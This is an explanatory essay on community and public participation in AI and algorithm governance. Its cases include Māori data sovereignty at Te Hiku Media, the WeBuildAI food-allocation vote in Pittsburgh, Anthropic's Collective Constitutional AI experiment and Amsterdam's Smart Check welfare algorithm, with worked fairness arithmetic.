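The argument has become more prominent in 2026. In June, *Digital Colonisation 2.0* (Husband, 2026) reported warnings from Māori experts that AI could become a new form of colonisation without stronger protection. In August, *Māori-Led AI* (Tukaki, 2026) announced a partnership that aims to base AI on tikanga, Māori custom. At an Indigenous technology summit in November, the Māori technologist Amber Craig argued that Māori data should stay in Māori hands. *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026) reports that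 Craig treats information as a living treasure with its own ancestry and sacredness, which people look after rather than own. This view is closer to Te Hiku's licence than to the ownership principle in OCAP, although in practice both require outsiders to ask permission first.

### Scraped recordings and expensive chips

In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet. OpenAI counted nearly 1,400 hours of Māori in the data, more than four times what Te Hiku's volunteers had recorded. Te Hiku objected publicly that nobody had asked Māori. The count may be too high, because OpenAI sorted the audio by language automatically and found that most of the audio labelled Welsh in one part of the collection was English. Still, a company with enough audio from other sources can build a Māori recogniser without using Te Hiku's archive.

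The licence offers no protection against this because it binds only people who obtain material from Te Hiku and accept the terms. It does not apply to someone who copies a Māori broadcast from a video site, and nobody can license the language itself. If a company did break the terms, Te Hiku would have to find out, which would be hard because AI developers seldom publish a full list of their training data. It might then have to sue a much richer opponent abroad. There is also no practical way to recall every copy of a trained model once a company has released it.

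Keeping the recordings to itself protects Te Hiku's archive better than the licence does, because a company cannot train on recordings it has never had. Te Hiku chose to build its own platform for its videos instead of relying on YouTube. But broadcasts help to keep a language alive only if people can hear them, and a determined company can probably record anything the public can play.

Te Hiku can still offer what scraped data may lack, such as consent, local dialects and people who notice when the software gets a word wrong. This advantage could shrink as general models improve. A learner with a free commercial tool on their phone may not care who trained it, just as loyalty did not keep users on MyKnet.org.

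Computing power is a further limit. A few hundred hours of speech and an existing model were enough for a useful recogniser, and other small language groups could do the same. Training a large general model is far more expensive, and an award of NZ$13 million over seven years, which also has to pay for staff and everything else, would cover little of the cost. Te Hiku also relies on Nvidia's chips, much as K-Net relies on Bell's lines. McIver wanted communities to have productive forces of their own, and Te Hiku has some of them. It owns the speech recordings, which would be the hardest part to buy because hardly any outsider could have persuaded 2,500 people to read aloud.

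### Who may decide for a people

In K-Net, each First Nation's elected government makes decisions about its own network, and in 2003 the chiefs of 53 First Nations passed a resolution supporting regional broadband. Voters can remove a chief who makes bad decisions. But it is still risky for one office to govern a village, employ many of its people and run their internet service, because anyone who criticises the council is also its customer. Members who have moved to a city may have little say, although the health and school records concern them too.

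A language is harder to govern, because no single body represents everyone with a stake in it. Te Hiku answers to five iwi in one region. Its contributors agreed to take part, but Māori belong to many other iwi with their own leaders and dialects, and plenty live in cities with only loose ties to any iwi. Te Tiriti o Waitangi, the 1840 treaty between Māori chiefs and the British Crown, gives Māori a strong claim on the government. *Māori Rights Must Shape AI Future, Says Dayle Takitimu* (Tukaki, 2026) reports that Takitimu, a Māori technology advocate, wants the treaty to shape the country's approach to AI. Even if the government agreed, it would still need to know which Māori organisation to ask.

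Other Māori have made the opposite choice to Te Hiku's. Microsoft added Māori to its translation service in 2019 with the support of the Māori Language Commission and Te Taka Keegan, a Māori computer scientist at the University of Waikato. The case for doing so is also about survival, because young people spend much of the day on their phones and a language that does not work there will lose ground. Te Hiku worries about who profits and who controls the result. A person could reasonably hold both concerns. Te Hiku was entitled to refuse on behalf of its own archive and the people who had recorded for it, but not on behalf of anyone else.

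## Voting on how an algorithm decides: a Pittsburgh food charity and a chatbot

Te Hiku and K-Net gained control by running the technology themselves. An organisation can also keep control of an algorithm and still let other people help decide how it works. Two American projects tried this by holding votes. In one, a food charity's staff, volunteers, donors and partner organisations voted on where surplus food should go. In the other, about 1,000 strangers voted on rules for a chatbot.

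### Surplus food in Pittsburgh

Volunteers for 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh, drive surplus food from shops, canteens and other donors to shelters, food pantries and similar organisations. In the late 2010s, employees called dispatchers still chose a recipient for each donation by hand. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues report in *WeBuildAI* (2019) that a dispatcher might have to place more than 100 donations on a busy day. Dispatchers often settled for whichever recipient was convenient, and a fifth of the organisations received 70 per cent of the donations.

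The charity wanted software that would save the dispatchers time and spread the food more evenly. Donors tend to be in wealthier areas, so sending food to the nearest recipient can neglect poor neighbourhoods, though it keeps the drive short. Sending it further helps people in greater need, but the charity may struggle to find a driver. Deciding how many extra miles to drive for a needier recipient is a value judgment, and the staff were unsure about it.

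The charity invited its contacts by e-mail, and the study began with 23 participants, counting a couple who took part together as one. Eight represented recipient organisations, six were donors, six were volunteers and three were the employees who oversaw the matching. The study lasted a year, with four or five sessions for each participant, and paid $10 an hour. Fifteen participants completed all the individual sessions. One participant was Asian and the rest were white.

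Nobody who ate the food took part. Lee and colleagues explain that the charity had no contact details for these people, who generally did not know how the food reached them, so staff at the pantries and shelters spoke for them. The situation is the same in Stoecker's soup kitchen, where the agency knows its clients well but is not the same as them. The charity had also decided that it wanted an algorithm before the participants joined, so they could influence how it ranked recipients but had no vote on whether to use one.

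### Turning choices into a model

The researchers first needed a list of factors, or features, for the algorithm to consider. In an earlier study with the charity, Lee, Kim and Lizarondo's *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services*, they had already asked the people involved what made an allocation fair. They kept the factors that people mentioned most often and for which reliable data existed:

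- the travel time from donor to recipient
- the number of people the recipient serves
- the income, poverty rate and access to fresh food in those people's neighbourhood
- the time since the recipient's last donation, and how many it had received in three months
- whether the food is common, such as bread, or less common, such as meat

They left out addresses and types of organisation, because these might hint at clients' race, age or sex and bias the answers. Such decisions limit the later vote to the factors that remain on the list.

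Each participant then spent an hour comparing pairs of imaginary recipients on a website. One might be a large pantry in a poor area 40 minutes away, and the other a small shelter nearby that had received nothing for ten weeks. After 40 to 50 such choices, the software estimated how much weight the person gave to each factor. It used these weights to score any recipient:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

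Each *x* is the recipient's value for one factor, scaled from 0 to 1, and each *w* is the participant's weight for it. People are not perfectly consistent, so the model adds some random error to each score. In the version that Procaccia (2026), in *Social Choice and AI*, presents to students, this gives a simple formula:

probability of choosing A over B = Φ(score of A − score of B)

Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts the difference between two options' scores into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50 per cent, and a difference of 1 gives about 84 per cent. Suppose a volunteer's weights are 3 for poverty and −2 for travel time. A pantry with values of 0.8 for poverty and 0.5 for travel time scores 2.4 − 1.0 = 1.4, and a shelter with values of 0.3 and 0.25 scores 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that this volunteer picks the pantry is about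 84 per cent. Fitting the model means adjusting the weights to make the volunteer's actual choices as probable as possible.

Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules by giving points to each factor. They then compared these rules with the model fitted to their choices, without knowing which was which, and picked the one that represented them better. Ten picked the fitted model and five picked their own rules. For the 14 people with complete results, the fitted models correctly predicted an average of 83 per cent of answers on 50 new pairs, and the written rules 78 per cent. But for one volunteer, the fitted model got only 56 per cent right, barely better than chance.

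The two methods could also produce different models of the same person. One employee's written rules favoured poor neighbourhoods, while her choices between pairs put more weight on travel time, because comparing pairs reminded her of her daily work. She chose the second model, which she found more practical. A man from a shelter kept his written rules, although they predicted his answers less well, because he thought policy should come from principles. A system that learns from people's choices will therefore pick up their habits and compromises along with their values, and they may want to keep only some of these.

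### Counting the votes

When a donation arrives, each participant's model ranks all the eligible recipients. The software then combines the rankings with the Borda count, a voting method that gives more points for a higher place. With *m* recipients, the one in place *k* gets *m* − *k* points, so three recipients would get 2, 1 and 0.

Suppose five models rank three possible recipients. Three of the models put the pantry first, the shelter second and the after-school club third. The other two put the shelter first, the club second and the pantry last.

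| Recipient | Points from three models | Points from two models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pantry | 3 × 2 = 6 | 2 × 0 = 0 | 6 |
| Shelter | 3 × 1 = 3 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 7 |
| After-school club | 3 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 |

The shelter wins, although most of the models put the pantry first. The Borda count tends to favour an option that nobody ranks very low over one that divides people. It is also fairly robust to imperfect predictions. In an informal version of the theorem given by Procaccia, who worked on the project, errors in the models are unlikely to reverse the order of two options if their true scores are far enough apart.

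A known weakness of the Borda count is that voters can gain by misreporting their views. If the three models in the example moved the shelter to last place, the pantry would win with 6 points to the club's 5 and the shelter's 4. Lee and colleagues think this is not a serious risk in their system because each participant trains a model to vote on many unforeseeable donations instead of ranking real recipients. This makes it hard to influence a particular donation. A pantry in a very poor area could still gain from every vote by exaggerating the importance of poverty, but the gain would probably be small with 23 models voting.

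All but one of the participants who discussed the matter thought votes should depend on people's roles. The researchers averaged the shares that participants proposed for each group, then divided each group's votes equally among its members.

| Group | Participants | Votes out of 100 | Votes per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 412 Food Rescue staff | 3 | 46 | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24 | 3.0 |
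| Volunteers | 6 | 19 | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 11 | 1.8 |

One employee thus had as much influence as five recipient organisations. The participants chose this weighting themselves, mostly because the staff knew the whole operation. Donors tended to give their own group the least. The groups outside the charity still held 54 votes between them, more than the token seats low on Arnstein's ladder. But the dispatcher made the final choice and could overrule the software, which displayed the top twelve recipients, their scores and each group's average ranking. Nearly all the participants liked this arrangement, since a dispatcher might know something that was not in the database.

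### Results on past donations

Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,760 donations that the charity had handled over five months in 2018. They compared its choices with those the dispatchers had made.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per recipient | 2 | 4 |
| Share of donations going to the least-served half of recipients | About 5% | About 20% |
| Gini index (0 is perfectly equal, 100 is one recipient getting everything) | 68 | 42 |
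| Median poverty rate in recipients' neighbourhoods | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm spread the food more evenly than the dispatchers had, sent more of it to poor areas, and slightly shortened the drives. On these figures, the charity could improve both fairness and efficiency, because the dispatchers' habits had not been very fair or efficient.

However, the test was a simulation. It excluded recipients that were closed or could not take the type of food, but it could not show whether the others would have accepted a donation that day or whether a volunteer would have driven it there. It also does not show that the voting caused the improvement. The only other algorithm in the comparison picked recipients at random and had an even lower Gini index, 32. A programmer who gave priority to nearby organisations that had not received food lately might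 have done as well as the 23 models. Testing this would have required comparing the models with an algorithm like that, designed without participants.

The effects on the people involved are easier to attribute to the process. Employees discovered that they disagreed about whether to favour larger organisations. They had also assumed that volunteers cared mainly about short drives, but some volunteers gave need as much weight as distance. Participants said that the process made the algorithm fairer and increased their trust in the charity. However, one volunteer, who still considered the algorithm fair, trusted the charity less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to poverty, income and food access.

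### What the charity uses now

Lee and colleagues planned to put the system into daily use, but the charity does not seem to have adopted the voting version. In a 2026 lecture, Procaccia still presented only the results on past donations. The charity now uses a simpler tool called Suggested Nonprofits, which Food Rescue Hero, a non-profit software platform, introduced for food rescue groups across North America. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* (July 2024) traces the tool to research with Lee but does not describe individual models or voting.

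Suggested Nonprofits removes recipients that are closed or cannot take the food. It then moves others up the list if they are near the donor or have not received anything for a while, the two factors the charity's staff weighted most heavily in the study. The tool leaves out neighbourhood food insecurity, which Food Rescue Hero says it would like to include once the figures are consistent across all the areas it serves. That is a reasonable explanation for a platform that works in many cities, but the volunteer who wanted more weight on need would find that need counts for less in the new tool than in the one she helped build.

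The new tool may still have made distribution fairer. Ridge reports in *People Over Algorithms* that the quarter of sites that had been receiving the fewest deliveries have received twice as many since the tool was introduced. Ridge works for Food Rescue Hero and gives no comparison group. Sites with unusually few deliveries in one period would probably get more in the next anyway, so the tool is unlikely to account for the whole increase.

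Lee and colleagues distinguish direct participation, in which people's input goes straight into the algorithm, from mediated participation, in which designers consider the input and then build what they think best. The project moved from direct to mediated participation. Mediated participation is easier to maintain, because nobody has to retrain 23 models when people leave or change their minds. It also lets the designers drop whatever they find impractical without asking the participants.

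412 Food Rescue has continued to work with researchers. *RescueLens* (Raman, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a language-model tool that has sorted volunteers' comments there since May 2025. The tool detects problems such as a closed pantry or wrong directions, and suggests which donors and recipients the staff should contact. The researchers asked three organisers what they needed. Volunteers' comments influence the service, but volunteers did not decide how the tool interprets them.

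### A public constitution for a chatbot

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a much larger vote in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public participation in technology. Anthropic already trained its models with a constitution, a written list of principles for their behaviour. The experiment tested whether members of the public could write one.

For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults through a survey company. The sample roughly matched the population by age, sex, income and region, but the company's tools could not balance it by race. The researchers also excluded anyone unfamiliar with generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Only 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT that March, so the filter may have removed a large group with different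 views.

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) reproduces the invitation to participants: "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" They used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements as examples. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding one. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person.

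The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything they judged irrelevant, which left 275 statements. One rejected statement would have had the AI report illegal activity, which the model had no means of doing. The training method can only teach a model to prefer one answer over another, so a demand that Anthropic not release the chatbot could not have become a principle either.

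To choose among the 275, they used a measure called group-aware consensus. Polis sorts participants into groups according to how they vote, and in this case it found two. The score for a statement is the estimated share of each group that agrees with it, multiplied together:

consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

Suppose group A is twice as large as group B, and 95 per cent of A and 30 per cent of B support a statement. About 73 per cent of all participants support it, but its score is only 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285. The cut-off was about 0.72, which a statement could reach with roughly 85 per cent support in both groups. The researchers chose this cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own.

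*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process more democratic than usual practice but also a kind of majority rule. The second description is only partly fair, because the formula lets a large minority block a statement that most people like. But it protects a minority only if its members vote alike often enough for the software to identify them as a group. Disabled people, for example, probably belonged to both of the groups it identified. A principle about accessibility was adopted because most other participants supported it, and disabled people could not have secured it by themselves.

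Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". During training, the model writes pairs of answers and an AI system picks the better one according to a principle. Further training makes the model more likely to give answers like the ones picked. The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and one on Anthropic's standard constitution, and kept everything else the same.

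### How the two models differed

About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for disabled people. It also tended to describe what the AI should do, while Anthropic's focused more on what it should avoid.

The models were almost equally capable. The public model scored 72.3 per cent on a test of general knowledge and 85.6 per cent on school mathematics, compared with 72.4 and 85.2 per cent for the standard one. Human raters found no clear difference in helpfulness but slightly preferred the standard model for harmlessness, by a margin that was only just statistically significant. The gap was 22 points on the Elo scale used to rank chess players, equivalent to winning about 53 of every 100 comparisons.

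The models differed most clearly in social bias. One test used questions that could not be answered from the given information, to see whether a model relied on a stereotype. The public model was less biased than the standard model in all nine categories, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the standard model declined to answer.

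On political questions, the public model was less representative of Americans' opinions, by two or three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers think this is because it refused to give an opinion more often. The participants had asked for impartiality, and refusing to give an opinion makes a model's answers less like those of people who have opinions.

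These results are encouraging, but the researchers did not directly measure whether the model followed the public's principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow a particular principle. The two constitutions differed in wording and repetition as well as content, and the researchers trained only one model on each, so some of the reduction in bias could come from phrasing or chance. Anthropic has since replaced that generation of models several times, so they are now only of historical interest.

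### Public input since 2023

The experiment had a small effect on Anthropic's products. In 2024 the company itself chose a principle from the experiment and added it to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. The principle was that the models should be understanding of disabled people and accessible to them. In January 2026 the company published a much longer constitution, which its own staff wrote with comments from outside experts and without a public vote.

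OpenAI took a similar approach to public input in 2025. It asked more than 1,000 people from several countries to judge possible answers to contentious requests, then compared their views with its Model Spec, the document describing how its models should behave. Where the two differed, OpenAI itself decided whether to change the document, and it revised some passages.

*The Right to AI* places arrangements like these in the second-lowest of its four tiers of public control, below government control and citizen control. Companies at this level collect some public input but still decide how their models behave and how much the input counts.

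A project in Montréal used public judgments to adjust a general-purpose model outside the company that made it. *The urban right to AI* describes the project's two years of work with 30 community organisations on what makes a public space inclusive. Participants proposed 634 concepts, which the project grouped into six criteria, and made 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images. The researchers used the comparisons to adjust Stable Diffusion XL, a publicly available image generator, to favour the kinds of street and square that people preferred.

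When residents compared the adjusted model with the original, they preferred the adjusted one in 700 judgments and the original in 300. In the other 1,100, just over half the total, they had no preference. The thesis treats these neutral answers as a sign that people need to discuss the question further, and warns against training the model harder to force a preference. This is sensible, because a neutral vote might mean that both pictures are fine, that both are bad or that neither shows what matters.

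*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests that different groups could each contribute a local model to a shared system. The models could then vote on decisions by Borda count, as in Pittsburgh. The researchers built and ran the technical system themselves and did not test this form of governance. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) applies a related idea to public budgets. Citizens on a committee define the areas they want projects to affect, and these become settings in the algorithm that divides the money.

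### Shared work and a sample of strangers

The main argument for national samples is scale. The Pittsburgh project needed a year to get 15 people through every session, and they considered eight factors and one kind of decision. A chatbot answers questions on almost any subject for hundreds of millions of people. Its developer could not interview a meaningful share of them for several hours each, and a small group of volunteers would have no right to speak for the rest. A random sample of 1,000 people can represent a whole country fairly well, and they can vote in an afternoon.

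This argument is convincing for rules that must apply to every user, but the votes it makes possible are shallow. Huang and colleagues found little polarisation among their participants, which is unsurprising because some of the statements were about being respectful or honest. As Lee and colleagues point out, people who share a moral principle often disagree about how to put it into practice. The Pittsburgh participants repeatedly had to choose between a poor neighbourhood and a short drive. The chatbot's voters judged each principle separately, and nobody asked them what the model should do when honesty conflicts with kindness. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such conflicts to the model.

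Continuing contact also gives people some leverage. A volunteer in Pittsburgh who dislikes the allocations can complain to staff she knows, talk to other drivers or stop driving, and the charity cannot deliver food without volunteers. The 1,002 people in the survey did not know one another and had no continuing role, so they would have had no organisation through which to object if Anthropic had ignored every vote. But the leverage in Pittsburgh was limited, since it did not keep the voting system in use.

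Critics of the national approach also object that it leaves the largest decisions with the company. Anthropic decided to build a chatbot, and it chose whom to ask, which statements were relevant and what to do with the result. Nobody voted on whether the company should sell the model to employers or police forces. A larger sample would not help, because the problem is which questions people may vote on. A company could put such questions to a representative sample and promise in advance to accept the answer.

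Scale is also less of an obstacle for many systems that communities have to deal with. A city's housing software may affect 20,000 applicants, and one council can decide whether to buy it. A few dozen applicants could study it for several months and report to the others, if someone paid them and the council had to act on what they decided. The larger difficulty would be finding representatives whom the other applicants accept.

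### How often participants decide

Both projects gave people more influence than usual. Most of the projects surveyed in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado et al., 2023) only consulted people. The participants included rideshare drivers, job applicants, and parents with their children, and the usual methods were interviews, design workshops and prototype tests. These methods can reveal what a driver dislikes about an app that assigns work, but they do not give the driver a vote on how it does so.

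The survey is now three years old, and Mushkani's newer collection is too selective to show whether practice in general has improved since.

Saxena, Chambers and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation*, see limited evidence that participatory design leads to responsible AI, though support for it is growing. They also warn of "pseudo-participation", in which an organisation borrows the methods without sharing influence. Projects have traditionally counted participants, recorded how diverse they were or surveyed their trust. The paper points to Boston, where officials also documented how public comments changed their plans. That is a better measure, but a city could still get credit for 20 small changes while ignoring a request to abandon the project.

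Public agencies face a further obstacle because most buy AI from private suppliers and cannot redesign it themselves. By the time residents see the system, the supplier may already have fixed its factors and weights. Saxena and colleagues suggest putting participation into the purchase contract, for example by requiring the supplier to hold workshops with residents during design and testing. A contract could also let the city cancel without penalty if residents reject the system, which would give the supplier a much stronger reason to listen to them.

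## Amsterdam's welfare algorithm and the residents' council that opposed it

Amsterdam developed its own welfare algorithm, so it could change the model without asking a supplier. Its welfare department began designing Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch) in 2019 to pick out the benefit applications that staff should investigate.

Caseworkers were already making this choice. When they flagged an application, investigators could demand bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit the applicant's home unannounced, and the payments might arrive late. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint report by MIT Technology Review, the newspaper Trouw and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports.

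The city wanted to investigate fewer people and be right more often about those it did investigate. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as keeping people out of debt rather than catching as many fraudsters as possible, since anyone who is overpaid has to repay the excess. Officials projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

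Amsterdam's officials knew how badly such a project could go. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. It resigned over the scandal in 2021. The city's officials thought they could do better with an open and thoroughly tested model. They also reasonably argued that doing nothing would leave a poor process in place.

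But the officials had chosen the problem. Advocates such as Anke van der Vliet, who has campaigned for welfare recipients since the 1970s, were more concerned that benefits lagged behind the cost of living, that recipients had to document every change in their lives, and that the city distrusted them.

### How Smart Check scored an application

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine. In its basic form, this kind of model learns how much each value of a feature should raise or lower a score, then adds up these amounts. Staff can therefore see which facts made an application look suspicious, which is much harder with most machine-learning models.

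The model used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age. They also avoided postcodes, which can act as a proxy for ethnicity because people of the same background often live near each other.

An application that scored above 0.56 went to the enforcement department. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check, an enforcement employee first checked whether the flag made sense. A second employee investigated, and a third, from another department, decided on the benefit. Caseworkers could also refer an application that the model had not flagged.

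The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, so it learned from the judgements of the caseworkers and investigators it was supposed to improve on. The city admitted that the labels were partly subjective. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* states that more than half of the training cases were labelled as worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people.

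### The advice to stop

Dutch law requires municipalities to involve welfare clients in policy, and Amsterdam did so through the Participatieraad, or participation council. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2015), the municipal ordinance that created it, allowed up to 15 members. At least a third of the seats were for clients speaking for themselves, and the rest for organisations such as client groups and trade unions. Members received an expense allowance. The mayor and aldermen had to explicitly consider the council's advice but did not have to follow it.

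The Smart Check team first presented its plan to the Participatieraad in late 2021, about two years into the work. The team explained the purpose, the data, the bias tests and the effect on caseworkers' jobs, and answered questions. Two more meetings followed. In March 2022 the Participatieraad advised the city to stop, because it believed the experiment interfered with people's fundamental rights.

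The city's project page, *Slimme Check* (Openresearch.amsterdam, 2024), sorts the objections into three groups. The first was that variables such as year of birth would build discrimination into the model. The second was that processing so much personal data to find a small number of irregularities was disproportionate. The third was that the city was using algorithms on its citizens without transparency or democratic control.

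The Participatieraad based its second objection on an estimate that about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. This fits the other figures, because if caseworkers flag 7 per cent of applications and more than half of those turn out to be fine, about 3 per cent remain. Of every 1,000 applicants the model profiled, about 970 would therefore have committed no fraud. The city could reply that caseworkers already read all 1,000 applications and that an honest mistake can also put someone in debt, but checking whether a person qualifies for a benefit is different from scoring their resemblance to people who were worth investigating in the past. The Participatieraad objected to the scoring, which a more accurate model would still do.

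The city acted mainly on the first objection. It reduced the number of variables and dropped age and others that might be discriminatory. On the second, Openresearch.amsterdam reports only that the team took extra care to show that it used personal data responsibly. The project went ahead. This case fits Pandey and Saxena's worry about official records well, since a request to remove a variable, unlike a request to abandon the model, gave the developers something to do.

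After six months the Participatieraad stopped taking part. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that its members would ever have agreed, because they had "too much emotion" about the benefits system. He may have been right that they would never have agreed, but people who had lived under that system had good reason to be emotional about it, and their argument about proportionality does not depend on how they felt.

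Three other advisers approved the project: the city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte. The elected city council did not hear about it until March 2023, the month officials planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that the council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote. Some American cities have laws requiring elected members to consent in advance to police surveillance technology. A similar law in Amsterdam would have forced a council debate much sooner.

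### Counting the first model's mistakes

In May 2022 the city tested the first model on recent applications. Investigators examined the applications it flagged to see how many warranted investigation, with no consequences for the applicants. The results showed bias against migrants and men, although the model had no variable for nationality or gender.

How serious the bias looks depends on the measure. If 1,000 people without Dutch nationality and 1,000 with it applied for welfare, then at the rates Lighthouse Reports gives, the model would flag 53.04 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants, or about 530 people, and 33.33 per cent of those flags, about 177, would be wrong. It would flag 34.58 per cent of the Dutch applicants, or about 346 people, and 39.60 per cent of those flags, about 137, would be wrong. Among people who did not need investigating, the model flagged 43.88 per cent of the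 non-Dutch and 25.86 per cent of the Dutch, also according to Lighthouse Reports. The last two rows below follow from these figures.

| Per 1,000 applicants (rounded) | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 530 | 346 |
| Flagged correctly | 354 | 209 |
| Flagged wrongly | 177 | 137 |
| Did need investigating, flagged or not | 597 | 470 |
| Did not need investigating, flagged or not | 403 | 530 |

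These counts give at least four reasonable measures of fairness, and they do not agree about which group is worse off.

| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 530 ÷ 1,000 = 53% | 346 ÷ 1,000 = 35% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of all applicants flagged wrongly | 177 ÷ 1,000 = 18% | 137 ÷ 1,000 = 14% | Non-Dutch |
| Chance of a flag for someone who did not need investigating | 177 ÷ 403 = 44% | 137 ÷ 530 = 26% | Non-Dutch |
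| Share of flags that were wrong | 177 ÷ 530 = 33% | 137 ÷ 346 = 40% | Dutch |

The measures divide the same mistakes by different totals. The model wrongly flagged more non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, but it also correctly flagged far more of them, so mistakes made up a smaller share of its non-Dutch flags. A non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong could complain of being much more likely to be investigated than a Dutch applicant in the same position, while a Dutch applicant under investigation could object that the city's flags were less reliable for Dutch people.

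The city chose the second measure, the share of all applicants whom the model wrongly flagged. It wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, and it thought the share of flags that were wrong measured efficiency more than harm to vulnerable groups. The choice is defensible but political, and the city made it before the elected council had heard of the project.

Improving fairness on one measure can worsen it on another. Suppose the city removes 40 of the wrong flags on non-Dutch applicants and changes nothing else. Each group then has 137 wrong flags per 1,000, which is fair by the city's measure. But 28 per cent of the flags on non-Dutch applicants are now wrong, against 40 per cent for Dutch applicants, so the gap in the share of flags that are wrong has grown from 6 percentage points to 12.

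Lighthouse Reports calls this kind of trade-off mathematically guaranteed, which is slightly too strong. The following equation shows what the mathematics does guarantee:

chance of a flag for someone who did not need investigating = p/(1 − p) × d/(1 − d) × c

Here *p* is the share of the group that needs investigating, *d* is the share of flags that are wrong, and *c* is the share of the cases needing investigation that the model catches. If two groups have the same *d* and *c* but a different *p*, the result must differ between them. A model that flags anyone wrongly therefore cannot have the same *d*, *c* and result for both groups, but a more accurate model could narrow several of these gaps at once.

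The difference in *p* is uncertain because it rests on the judgement of the city's own staff, who decided that 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants and 47 per cent of the Dutch applicants needed investigating. If the staff were quicker to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, that bias accounts for part of the difference. Both percentages are also far higher than caseworkers saw in normal work, so the table illustrates how the measures behave but does not show what an ordinary group of 1,000 applicants would have experienced.

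### Reweighting and the pilot

The city had also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before automating a task. It found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the opposite of the model's bias.

To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Among the cases worth investigating, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the other cases, they did the reverse. This weakened the link the model had indirectly learned between non-Western nationality and suspicion.

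The first model had been almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality, and the city's correction removed most of that gap on the test data. In internal tests, the model was also 20 per cent more accurate than the caseworkers. But the city corrected only for nationality. Men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate and researcher who advised the city, warned that a model could be fair to migrants on average and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods.

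In 2023 the city tried the model on about 1,600 real applications, and this time the flags had consequences. The pilot ran from April to August according to Openresearch.amsterdam, from April to July according to the Algorithm Register, and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The first two sources are the city's own descriptions of the project. Lighthouse Reports took its dates from a study of the pilot's results, so its later start may only reflect which applications were in the data.

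The more important disagreement is about the model's performance. Openresearch.amsterdam, citing the city's final evaluation, reports that the model "appeared to perform better than the old method" and produced fewer false positives. Lighthouse Reports found that it mostly led to more investigations and was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation.

Both accounts rely on the city's data. Privacy law prevented the city from handing over individual records, so Lighthouse Reports wrote tests that officials ran on the real data, and it published the resulting counts. It acknowledges that the city could not exactly reproduce some earlier results. Even so, its account is more convincing, because other people can check the counts and because the city probably would not have abandoned a clear improvement. Neither comparison with the caseworkers clearly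 isolates the model's effect. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced their screening during the pilot, but the joint article describes a person reviewing each application alongside it.

The model probably flagged too many people because its threshold was too low. It was trained on data in which most cases were worth investigating, but then used to score ordinary applicants, most of whom did not need investigating. Raising the threshold would have fixed the over-flagging.

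The bias was harder to explain because it had reversed. The model was now 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. The city concluded that it could not tell whether the model discriminated, which is understandable with so few applications. If there were equal numbers of men and women and the model had wrongly flagged 80 men, a rate 22 per cent higher would mean about 98 women, and chance could quite easily produce a difference of 18. But the city had promised a model that did not discriminate, and an inconclusive result was not enough to keep that promise.

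### Who stopped it

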